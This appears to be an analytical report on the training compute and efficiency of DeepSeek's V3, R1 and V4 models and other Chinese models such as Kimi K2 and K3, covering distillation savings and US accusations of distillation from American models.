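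Evidence on how much the extra compute helps is limited. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted much better results from larger RL runs, because R1-Zero's scores kept improving during training. But R1's last round of RL added only 1.7 points on AIME and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gains to the large amount of reasoning training in earlier stages. The last round was also short and aimed mainly at general helpfulness, so its small gains don't prove that RL had reached its limit. AIME also leaves little room for another gain as large as the first, since a model at 80% can improve by at most 20 points.

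The recipe also needs tasks that software can check quickly and reliably. When DeepSeek trained for longer with a model that judged helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so it used such rewards only briefly. For software engineering, checking each attempt took too long for large-scale RL. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with V3's 42.0%. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, where DeepSeek could check answers easily, R1's rating was 2,029, compared with V3's 1,134.

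## How much compute did training on other models' outputs save?

Training on a stronger model's outputs probably reduces the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but less than tenfold. On narrow tests such as competition mathematics, the saving can be much larger. DeepSeek improved the chat version of V3 by training it on answers from R1. US agencies have accused DeepSeek of training V3 and R1 on the outputs of American models. Most of the models the agencies list came out after the original R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

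### How the teacher's compute goes uncounted

Epoch AI notes that distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Developers now also use the word for training on text the teacher generated, and that looser sense applies here.

A student model's compute count leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, although the quality of the teacher's text depended on it. Training on a million tokens of correct worked solutions takes the same compute as training on a million tokens of ordinary web text, but a model may learn far more mathematics from the solutions. A scaling law fitted to models trained on ordinary text will therefore predict too low a score for the student.

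Distillation helps most with skills the student would rarely discover on its own. A model too weak to learn from its own attempts in RL can still learn from a teacher's correct solutions. The student also learns from each token of a solution, whereas RL gives it only one reward for a whole answer.

### How R1 helped to train V3

The specialist models that wrote reasoning examples for V3's chat version learned partly from an internal version of R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes R1's answers as accurate but too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained each specialist on both ordinary answers and R1's, then used RL to teach it to check its work as R1 did but write more concisely.

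V3's cost table lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, while the published R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of V3's pre-training. If the internal version of R1 that V3 learned from took as many, its training used 29 times the GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training. Adding those hours would raise V3's total by only 5%, provided that DeepSeek also built the internal version on V3's base model, but the omitted training contributed a lot to some of V3's scores.

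DeepSeek measured the effect on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, by training one version on short worked answers and another on answers from the specialist models.

| Test | Short worked answers | Specialists' answers | Change in answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 → 1,510 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 → 783 |

The gain in mathematics is about what four times as much training compute would produce, judging by the slope of the Llama 3.1 line for MATH. The gain in programming is about what 2.7 times as much would produce, if LiveCodeBench scores rise with compute as they do on MBPP, a simpler Python test. Part of the mathematics gain must come from the longer answers. Programming answers grew by only 9%, so longer answers probably explain less of that gain.

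Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B shows the same effect. On MATH, V3's base model scored 61.6% and Llama's scored 49.0%, a gap equivalent to about four times as much compute on the Llama slope. On MATH-500, V3's chat version scored 90.2% and Llama's scored 73.8%, equivalent to about 20 times as much. DeepSeek credits the R1 data for V3's strength in mathematics, although other differences in post-training probably contributed. An analyst who fitted a scaling law to chat models' mathematics scores would have attributed to V3's pre-training an advantage that came partly from R1.

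### The Qwen models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also used R1's 4.3 billion tokens of training examples to train several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The examples amount to 0.02% of the 18 trillion tokens in Qwen2.5's pre-training. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them three times would take only about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pre-training.

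The students' scores come from Epoch AI. The last row shows Alibaba's own chat version of its largest Qwen2.5 model, which DeepSeek tested for the V3 report.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's answers | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on R1's answers | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
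| Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's answers | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on R1's answers | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B chat version | 7.8 × 10^24 | 23.3 | 80.0 | 49.0 |

The savings are very large compared with Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter chat model. The 14-billion-parameter student beat it on all three tests with a fifth of the training compute. The 7-billion student matched it on GPQA's science questions with a tenth of the compute, and even the smallest student beat it in mathematics with 2%. DeepSeek started the two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had given extra mathematics training, so their mathematics scores overstate the effect of distillation.

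This comparison also mixes the benefit of learning from R1 with the benefit of learning to reason at length, which the 72-billion-parameter model did not do. The students saved much less compute relative to R1, which reasons in the same way. The 32-billion-parameter student used about as much compute as R1 and still scored lower on every test.

Epoch AI suggests that a distilled model should keep about 95% of the original's benchmark performance. By that standard, the 7-billion-parameter student passes on MATH-500 with 4.5 times less compute than R1. No student passes on AIME or GPQA, where the largest one kept 91% and 87% of R1's score, so distillation saved no pre-training compute on those two tests. It still let DeepSeek add most of R1's reasoning ability to another model without repeating R1's reinforcement learning.

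### Savings across many tasks

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Because the two results differ so much, Epoch AI doubts that either shows how much compute distillation saves across a wide range of tasks.

Epoch AI's best evidence on broad capability is Olmo 3, an open model from the US research institute Ai2. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which means a sixth of the compute under the 6ND rule. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

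OpenAI's "mini" models provide weaker evidence. Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. A model with fewer parameters also doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, because a developer can train it on more tokens. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, so the smaller models processed as much text as the larger one.

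From this evidence, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation causes a several-fold reduction, but probably less than tenfold, in the compute needed to approach the best models' broad capabilities. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. It also expects developers to need large-scale RL of their own, since copying answers is unlikely to teach a model to reason well in many different settings. Distilled models may also do worse on unfamiliar tests than their benchmark scores suggest.

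### The accusations against DeepSeek

The first accusations came soon after R1's release. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated.

DeepSeek's researchers answered later that year, during peer review of their *Nature* paper on R1. They told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Outsiders can't check this denial without the training data. It also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek could still have used other companies' models, or used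 OpenAI's for tasks such as writing.

DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by AI models. Some of those pages contained OpenAI answers, so V3 may still have learned from them indirectly. Other developers also train on web text, so they probably collected such pages too. If so, this indirect distillation also helped the reference models and explains little of V3's lead over them.

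In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The security publication Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI attributes at least 10 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves at most 6 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, 6 million exchanges would contain 60 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of the text in V3's pre-training but 14 times as much as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. A much smaller share of those tokens could therefore still improve a model's post-training.

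In a broader accusation on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling US models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the resulting models appear to match US capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. That is consistent with the Qwen students' results, which came closest to R1's on mathematics and fell further behind on science.

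The most detailed accusations came on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, and said that Moonshot had used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also said that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

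China rejected the accusations the next day. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the ministry as saying that they also lacked a legal basis. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to AP. The ministry is right that distillation is not confined to China. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But other companies' use of distillation doesn't show whether DeepSeek used it.

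### The dates of the source models

The agencies name 12 US models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Only models released before R1 came out in January 2025 could have contributed to the original versions.

| Source model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available for the original V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes |
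| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini | unclear |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | no |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no |

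Nine of the 12 came out too late. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, when the period given by the agencies ends. This doesn't disprove the accusation, because DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May and further versions of V3 later that year. The agencies don't say which versions they mean or give a number of tokens for DeepSeek alone.

The older models on the list are unlikely to be the source of R1's mathematical ability. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems, fewer than the 15.6% that V3's base model solved before any RL. GPT-4o could have supplied useful examples of writing or answering questions, and both are among the skills the agencies say DeepSeek copied. Their detailed list of those skills doesn't include mathematics.

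Researchers also try to guess which models learned from one another by comparing the words and phrases each model overuses. Epoch AI says the results could suggest that DeepSeek first trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's Gemini. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

### Whether the $5.6 million was misleading

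The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean the price of buying the data, the omitted amount is probably small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost $43,000, less than 1% of V3's reported cost. Even 60 billion tokens would cost $600,000, or about 11%.

If they mean what US companies spent developing the source models, the omitted cost could be far larger than $5.6 million. But those companies developed their models for millions of other customers, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the cost to assign to DeepSeek. Under either meaning, DeepSeek's own training compute is still 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The accusation is about how V3 became so capable with that compute, not whether DeepSeek reported that figure correctly.

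### How large a correction to make

Adding the teacher's full training compute to the student's would usually overcorrect. For the smallest Qwen student, it would raise the total from 1.6 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than R1 used, even though the student scored far lower than R1. A closed teacher's training compute is usually unknown anyway.

A more practical approach is to divide the student's compute multiplier by the estimated saving from distillation. For a model heavily distilled from a stronger one, Epoch AI's judgement supports dividing by about 3 on broad tests, though anything from 1 to 10 is possible. The divisor could be much larger on mathematics alone.

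The evidence doesn't support a specific correction for V3's base model. DeepSeek denies deliberately using AI-written text in pre-training, and the agencies' accusations mostly concern skills that developers teach in post-training. The next table uses V3's multipliers from DeepSeek's own tests on MMLU, MATH and MBPP to show what would follow if the denial were false.

| Assumed saving from distillation | V3's remaining multiplier against Llama 3.1 | V3's remaining multiplier against Qwen2.5 |
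|---|---|---|
| None | 24–36 | 2–3 |
| 3 times | 8–12 | 0.7–1 |
| 6 times | 4–6 | 0.3–0.5 |
| 10 times | 2.4–3.6 | 0.2–0.3 |

Even a tenfold saving would leave V3 ahead of the Llama line, but a threefold saving would remove its lead over Qwen2.5. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is less certain because Alibaba trained that model partly on text from its own earlier models. If both models benefited from distillation, an analyst should correct only for the difference in how much compute it saved them.

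R1 needs no correction for the teachers that DeepSeek has disclosed, because its reported GPU-hours already include R1-Zero's training. For V3's chat version, an analyst should divide the multiplier by about 3 in programming and 4 in mathematics, based on the test with DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek published no such test for general knowledge, but any correction there should be small, because all of V3's post-training raised its MMLU score by only 1.4 points.

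## Did later Chinese models repeat the result?

Like DeepSeek-V3, several later Chinese models came close to the best US models with modest training compute, but the strongest ones used more compute than V3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 8% less compute than V3 and beat it on almost every test of base models. By 2026, DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro with three times V3's compute, and Moonshot had probably trained Kimi K3 with three to seven times V3's compute. Most of the efficiency gains that outsiders can measure are close to or below the usual rate of algorithmic progress.

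### The models and their compute

The table applies the 6ND rule to seven models released after R1, with V3 for comparison.

| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Compute ÷ V3's | A leading US model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
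| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 (assumed) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.9 | Claude Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 | 37 | at least 15.7 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1,040 | 32.6 | about 30.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 | GPT-5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
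| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 15–36 (assumed) | 0.9–2.2 × 10^25 | 3–7 | Claude Fable 5 |

The table assumes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, the number *UberWeb* lists for a smaller model in the same family. The count for V3.2 is V3's total plus the 944 billion tokens of continued pre-training reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It leaves out any tokens DeepSeek used for the versions in between. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a copy of Moonshot's model description that a user posted on Hugging Face, lists about 15 trillion tokens of text and images on top of K2's original training. The figures for both V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

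These totals all exclude reinforcement learning (RL) and other post-training. The US developers have not published the training compute of the models in the last column, so the table can't show how much less compute the Chinese models used. V3 is a better reference because its compute is known.

### Kimi K2 as a test of V3's efficiency

Kimi K2 is a close match for V3. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of layers, the same width and the same type of attention. Its training compute was

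6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

K2 used 0.92 times as much training compute as V3. If Moonshot had been as efficient as DeepSeek, K2 should have scored slightly lower than V3. Moonshot tested both base models in its own framework with identical settings, so the comparison doesn't depend on scores from two different companies.

The next table adjusts V3's score on each benchmark for the small difference in compute. It uses the slope of the Llama 3.1 line for MMLU and MATH and the slope from Mertens and colleagues for MMLU-Pro. For EvalPlus, which averages the scores on HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of both, it uses the Llama slope for MBPP. One column also allows for seven months of algorithmic progress at 6× a year, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.8.

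| Benchmark | V3's score | Estimate for K2 at V3's efficiency | Estimate with seven months of progress | K2's score | K2's multiplier relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.1 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.6 | 59.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 61.7 | 61.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 2.9 |
| EvalPlus | 65.6 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 16 |

K2 scored above the uncorrected estimate on all four benchmarks. The corrected estimate was within about a point on MMLU-Pro and MATH, 2 points too high on MMLU and 9 points too low on programming. An analyst who knew V3's scores and assumed progress of 6× a year would therefore have predicted K2's scores fairly well, except in programming. K2 beat V3 on 21 of the 23 benchmarks in Moonshot's comparison and lost narrowly on the other two, a set of difficult science questions and a Chinese mathematics test.

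The multipliers still depend on who ran the tests. V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro in DeepSeek's tests and 60.6% in Moonshot's. Using the higher score reduces K2's multiplier on that benchmark from 3.3 to 2.0. V3's MMLU-Pro multiplier relative to Qwen2.5-72B falls from 5 in DeepSeek's tests to 1.8 in Moonshot's, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 2 points higher than V3.

Moonshot's report describes several changes that could explain K2's advantage. The easiest to measure is sparsity, the total number of routed experts divided by the number each token uses. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 32, while K2 uses 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48. In Moonshot's experiments with small models, a sparsity of 48 reached the same loss with 1.15 times less compute than a sparsity of 32, and 1.69 times less than a sparsity of 8. The extra sparsity therefore explains only a small part of a threefold gain,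 and most of the benefit of sparsity was already in V3's design.

Moonshot also used a different optimizer, Muon. The company reports that in earlier experiments Muon substantially outperformed the standard optimizer, AdamW, on models of the same size with the same compute. But at larger scale, Muon made some values in the model's attention layers grow so large that training could fail. To prevent this, Moonshot shrank the parameters that produced those values whenever the values passed a threshold. It reports no sudden jumps in loss over the whole run.

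Moonshot also had a language model rewrite high-quality documents in different styles, so that K2 could train on the same facts several times without memorising one wording. In a test on an early version of K2, ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8% on SimpleQA's factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Both methods use about the same number of tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about the same compute for both. The rule leaves out the compute used by the rewriting model. It would also leave out any training on answers from US models, which US agencies accuse Moonshot of doing.

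Moonshot halved the number of attention heads in K2 to make long conversations cheaper to run, although its experiments showed that doubling the heads lowered the loss by 0.5–1.2%. K2's multiplier would probably have been slightly higher if Moonshot had optimized only for training compute.

The finished chat version was near the frontier among models that answer without extended reasoning. It scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5% for Claude Opus 4, and 75.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 74.9% for Opus 4. In July 2025 it ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Moonshot tested the rival models with extended reasoning switched off, so its benchmark table understates the best that US companies offered at the time.

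### What K2's training would have cost

K2's final training run would have cost roughly $3.4–5.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate assumes that the run used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 30–50% of the H800 chip's 16-bit peak, which would take 1.7–2.8 million GPU-hours. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, as DeepSeek did with V3, but did its calculations in a 16-bit format because early experiments suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might harm performance.

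A claim that K2's final run cost about $5 million would therefore be no more surprising than DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, and it would leave out the same development costs. V4-Pro would cost about $16 million to pre-train at V3's speed and price. DeepSeek probably spent more, because V4's training was less smooth than V3's. The V4 team reports repeated jumps in loss, which kept recurring even after they returned to an earlier saved version of the model. Retraining from a saved version adds GPU-hours that an estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves out.

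### Qwen3 and the cost of a small model

Qwen3-235B-A22B did worse than V3 for its compute. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, it took 1.4 times V3's compute, but in Moonshot's comparison it scored below the March 2025 update of V3 on most tests. It scored 77.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 81.2% for the updated V3, and 13.2% on SimpleQA, against 27.7%. Based on the MMLU-Pro scores, Qwen3's multiplier is about 0.35 relative to the updated V3.

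Most of this shortfall could come from how Alibaba divided the compute between parameters and training tokens. It trained Qwen3 on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter, four times as many as V3, which took extra compute but made the model cheaper to run. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a balanced model could reach Qwen3's loss with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and V3's with 1.45 × 10^24. Using those figures instead of the raw compute raises Qwen3's multiplier to about 0.8.

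This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with K2 because it uses chat models with different post-training. Moonshot's tests also excluded the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering.

### Whether efficiency kept improving at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V4 models show how much the company's own efficiency improved in the 16 months after V3. DeepSeek tested the V4 and V3.2 base models in the same framework. V4-Flash used about 30% less compute than V3.2 and scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks, lower on six and the same on one. V4-Pro used 2.8 times as much compute as V3.2 and scored higher on 21 of the 24.

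The multipliers below are relative to V3.2 and use the same slopes as before.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4-Flash's multiplier | V4-Pro's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These gains are small. V3.2's base model is V3's with some extra training, so it makes sense to compare them with 16 months of progress. At 3× a year, that would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4.3. V4-Flash achieved at most half that factor, and V4-Pro was no more efficient than V3.2.

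The result is less stark after correcting for unbalanced training. V4-Flash had about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, so much of its compute brought little improvement. Replacing each model's compute with the amount needed to reach the same loss with a balanced ratio of tokens to parameters raises V4-Flash's multipliers to between 3 and 6, about the usual trend. The same correction barely raises V4-Pro's multipliers, which become 0.7–1.4. These corrected figures are approximate because the formula ignores inactive parameters.

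The choice of benchmark matters more for V4-Pro. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, V3.2 scored 28.3%, V4-Flash 30.1% and V4-Pro 55.2%. On FACTS Parametric, another test of what a model remembers, V4-Pro scored 62.6%, up from 27.1% for V3.2. Extra compute and more total parameters may have helped V4-Pro store many more facts, while its MMLU score had little room to rise. On MMLU alone, DeepSeek would appear to have gained little from tripling its compute, despite V4-Pro's large gains on the factual tests.

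DeepSeek also devoted much of its work on V4 to making the model cheaper to run. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for earlier tokens. These reductions make long tasks affordable but have little effect on capability per training FLOP.

### How post-training budgets grew

DeepSeek improved V3's base model more by increasing post-training compute than by extending pre-training. V3.2 has the same number of parameters as V3 and only slightly more pre-training compute, yet DeepSeek reports that it performs about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. A scaling law based on pre-training compute would have predicted almost no improvement over V3.

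| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | Share of V3's pre-training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2 | over 266,000 | over 10% |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the last share as a percentage of pre-training cost. The hours are based on the assumption that this cost is the 2.664 million GPU-hours reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The share could be much smaller if measured in FLOP, because R1-Zero's chips probably averaged only a few percent of their peak speed during RL.

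DeepSeek used the larger budget for a wider range of tasks. It trained specialist models with RL in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching for information. It used these models to generate training examples for the final model, which then went through thousands more steps of RL. For tool-use tasks, DeepSeek generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. An experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, had fewer limits on reasoning length. DeepSeek reports that this version reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

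V4's post-training compute is harder to count. DeepSeek again trained a separate specialist model for each area, then trained one model to match the probabilities the specialists gave to each next token. This distillation replaced the final round of RL. Each specialist needs its own training run, and the 6ND figure for V4-Pro doesn't include these runs. As post-training grows, comparisons based on pre-training tokens leave out more of the compute behind a model's scores.

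Moonshot also increased its pre-training compute. It built K2.5 by training K2's base model on 15 trillion more tokens, which roughly doubled the total compute. An analyst who used K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 would have overestimated Moonshot's compute efficiency by a factor of about two.

### Kimi K3 and the models of summer 2026

With Kimi K3, Moonshot increased both efficiency and compute. Moonshot claims in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, but doesn't explain how it measured this. K3 came out a year after K2, so this is slightly slower than progress of 3× a year.

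The increase in K3's active parameters alone implies that training compute grew more than efficiency did. The model card *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists 104 billion active parameters, about 3.2 times as many as K2 has. If K3 was trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, like the other models in the first table, it took between 3 and 7 times K2's training compute. Multiplying this by the claimed efficiency gain gives 8 to 19 times as much effective compute, and raw compute accounts for more than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

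Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In Moonshot's comparison, K3 beat Fable 5 on three of eight coding tests and scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond against Fable 5's 92.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, K3 scored 43.5%, well behind Fable 5's 53.3%.

AsiaOne reported scores from early August 2026 for several of these models on one version of the Intelligence Index, which combined nine benchmarks at the time.

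| Model | Index score | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.AI, also called Zhipu) | 51 | unknown |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 0.9–2.2 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | at least 59 | unpublished |

K3 scored 7 points above V4-Flash with about 4 to 9 times as much pre-training compute. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that Chinese developers no longer needed more compute to build more capable models. V4-Flash is the better example of a low-compute success because it used less pre-training compute than V3 and matched Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, though that is one of Google's smaller models.

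Scores from different versions of the index can't be combined. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* (2026) gives the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 39.5 in October. The drop from 50 probably reflects a change in the index rather than a worse model.

News coverage in 2026 often described Chinese models as efficient because they were cheap to run. AsiaOne reported that Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, estimated an average cost per test of 3 cents for V4-Flash, 86 cents for K3 and $3.15 for Fable 5. The price depends on the company's profit margin, the number of active parameters and how many tokens the model writes. K3 cost 29 times as much to run as V4-Flash, but it probably took only 4 to 9 times as much compute to train. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan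 Burke, who credits Chinese companies with cutting the computation in attention about tenfold. Such savings matter most for long texts, which make up only a small part of pre-training.

### The gap in compute budgets

US companies still have far more compute than Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These budgets include research and serving customers as well as final training runs. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 74%.

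Epoch AI's data on individual training runs show that the gap in training compute between US and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. That trend is hard to interpret because the largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI thinks xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficiently, and suspects the same of the Chinese company ByteDance and its Doubao Pro model. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in companies' overall compute has stayed about the same, and that this explains why Chinese models have not fallen far behind.

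DeepSeek's models are consistent with a slowly widening gap between the company and its leading US competitors. V4-Pro used three times V3's pre-training compute 16 months later, or about 2.3 times as much per year. If the leading US companies increased theirs fourfold a year, as assumed earlier for GPT-4's successors, their compute lead would have grown. *DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledges that the model was trained with fewer total FLOP than leading closed models. It also attributes open models' weakness on difficult tasks to too little post-training.

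Greater efficiency can narrow the capability gap only if rivals don't make the same gains. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute can find better methods much faster, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Richer companies can also copy what Chinese developers publish. V3's main methods were public from December 2024, so any US developer could have adopted them in its next model. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

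The counterargument is that scarcity forces companies to take risks. A developer with a small budget may try unproven methods that a richer rival would avoid on a much larger run. Burke makes a similar argument about Chinese work on attention. V3 and K2 are good evidence that such methods can succeed, but their developers still chose to train later models with more compute.

DeepSeek plans a much larger increase. International Business Times reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, almost 80 times the number of chips it used to train V3. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly estimated that training a model comparable to OpenAI's largest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. If DeepSeek believed that better methods could replace most of that compute, it would have less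 reason to install so many chips.

### What developers no longer disclose

The test that V3 made possible requires a model's active parameter count, its training token count and its base model's scores. DeepSeek published all three for V3 and both V4 models, and Moonshot published them for K2. At K3's launch, Moonshot gave only the total parameter count. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the active parameter count, training data and training methods among the undisclosed details.

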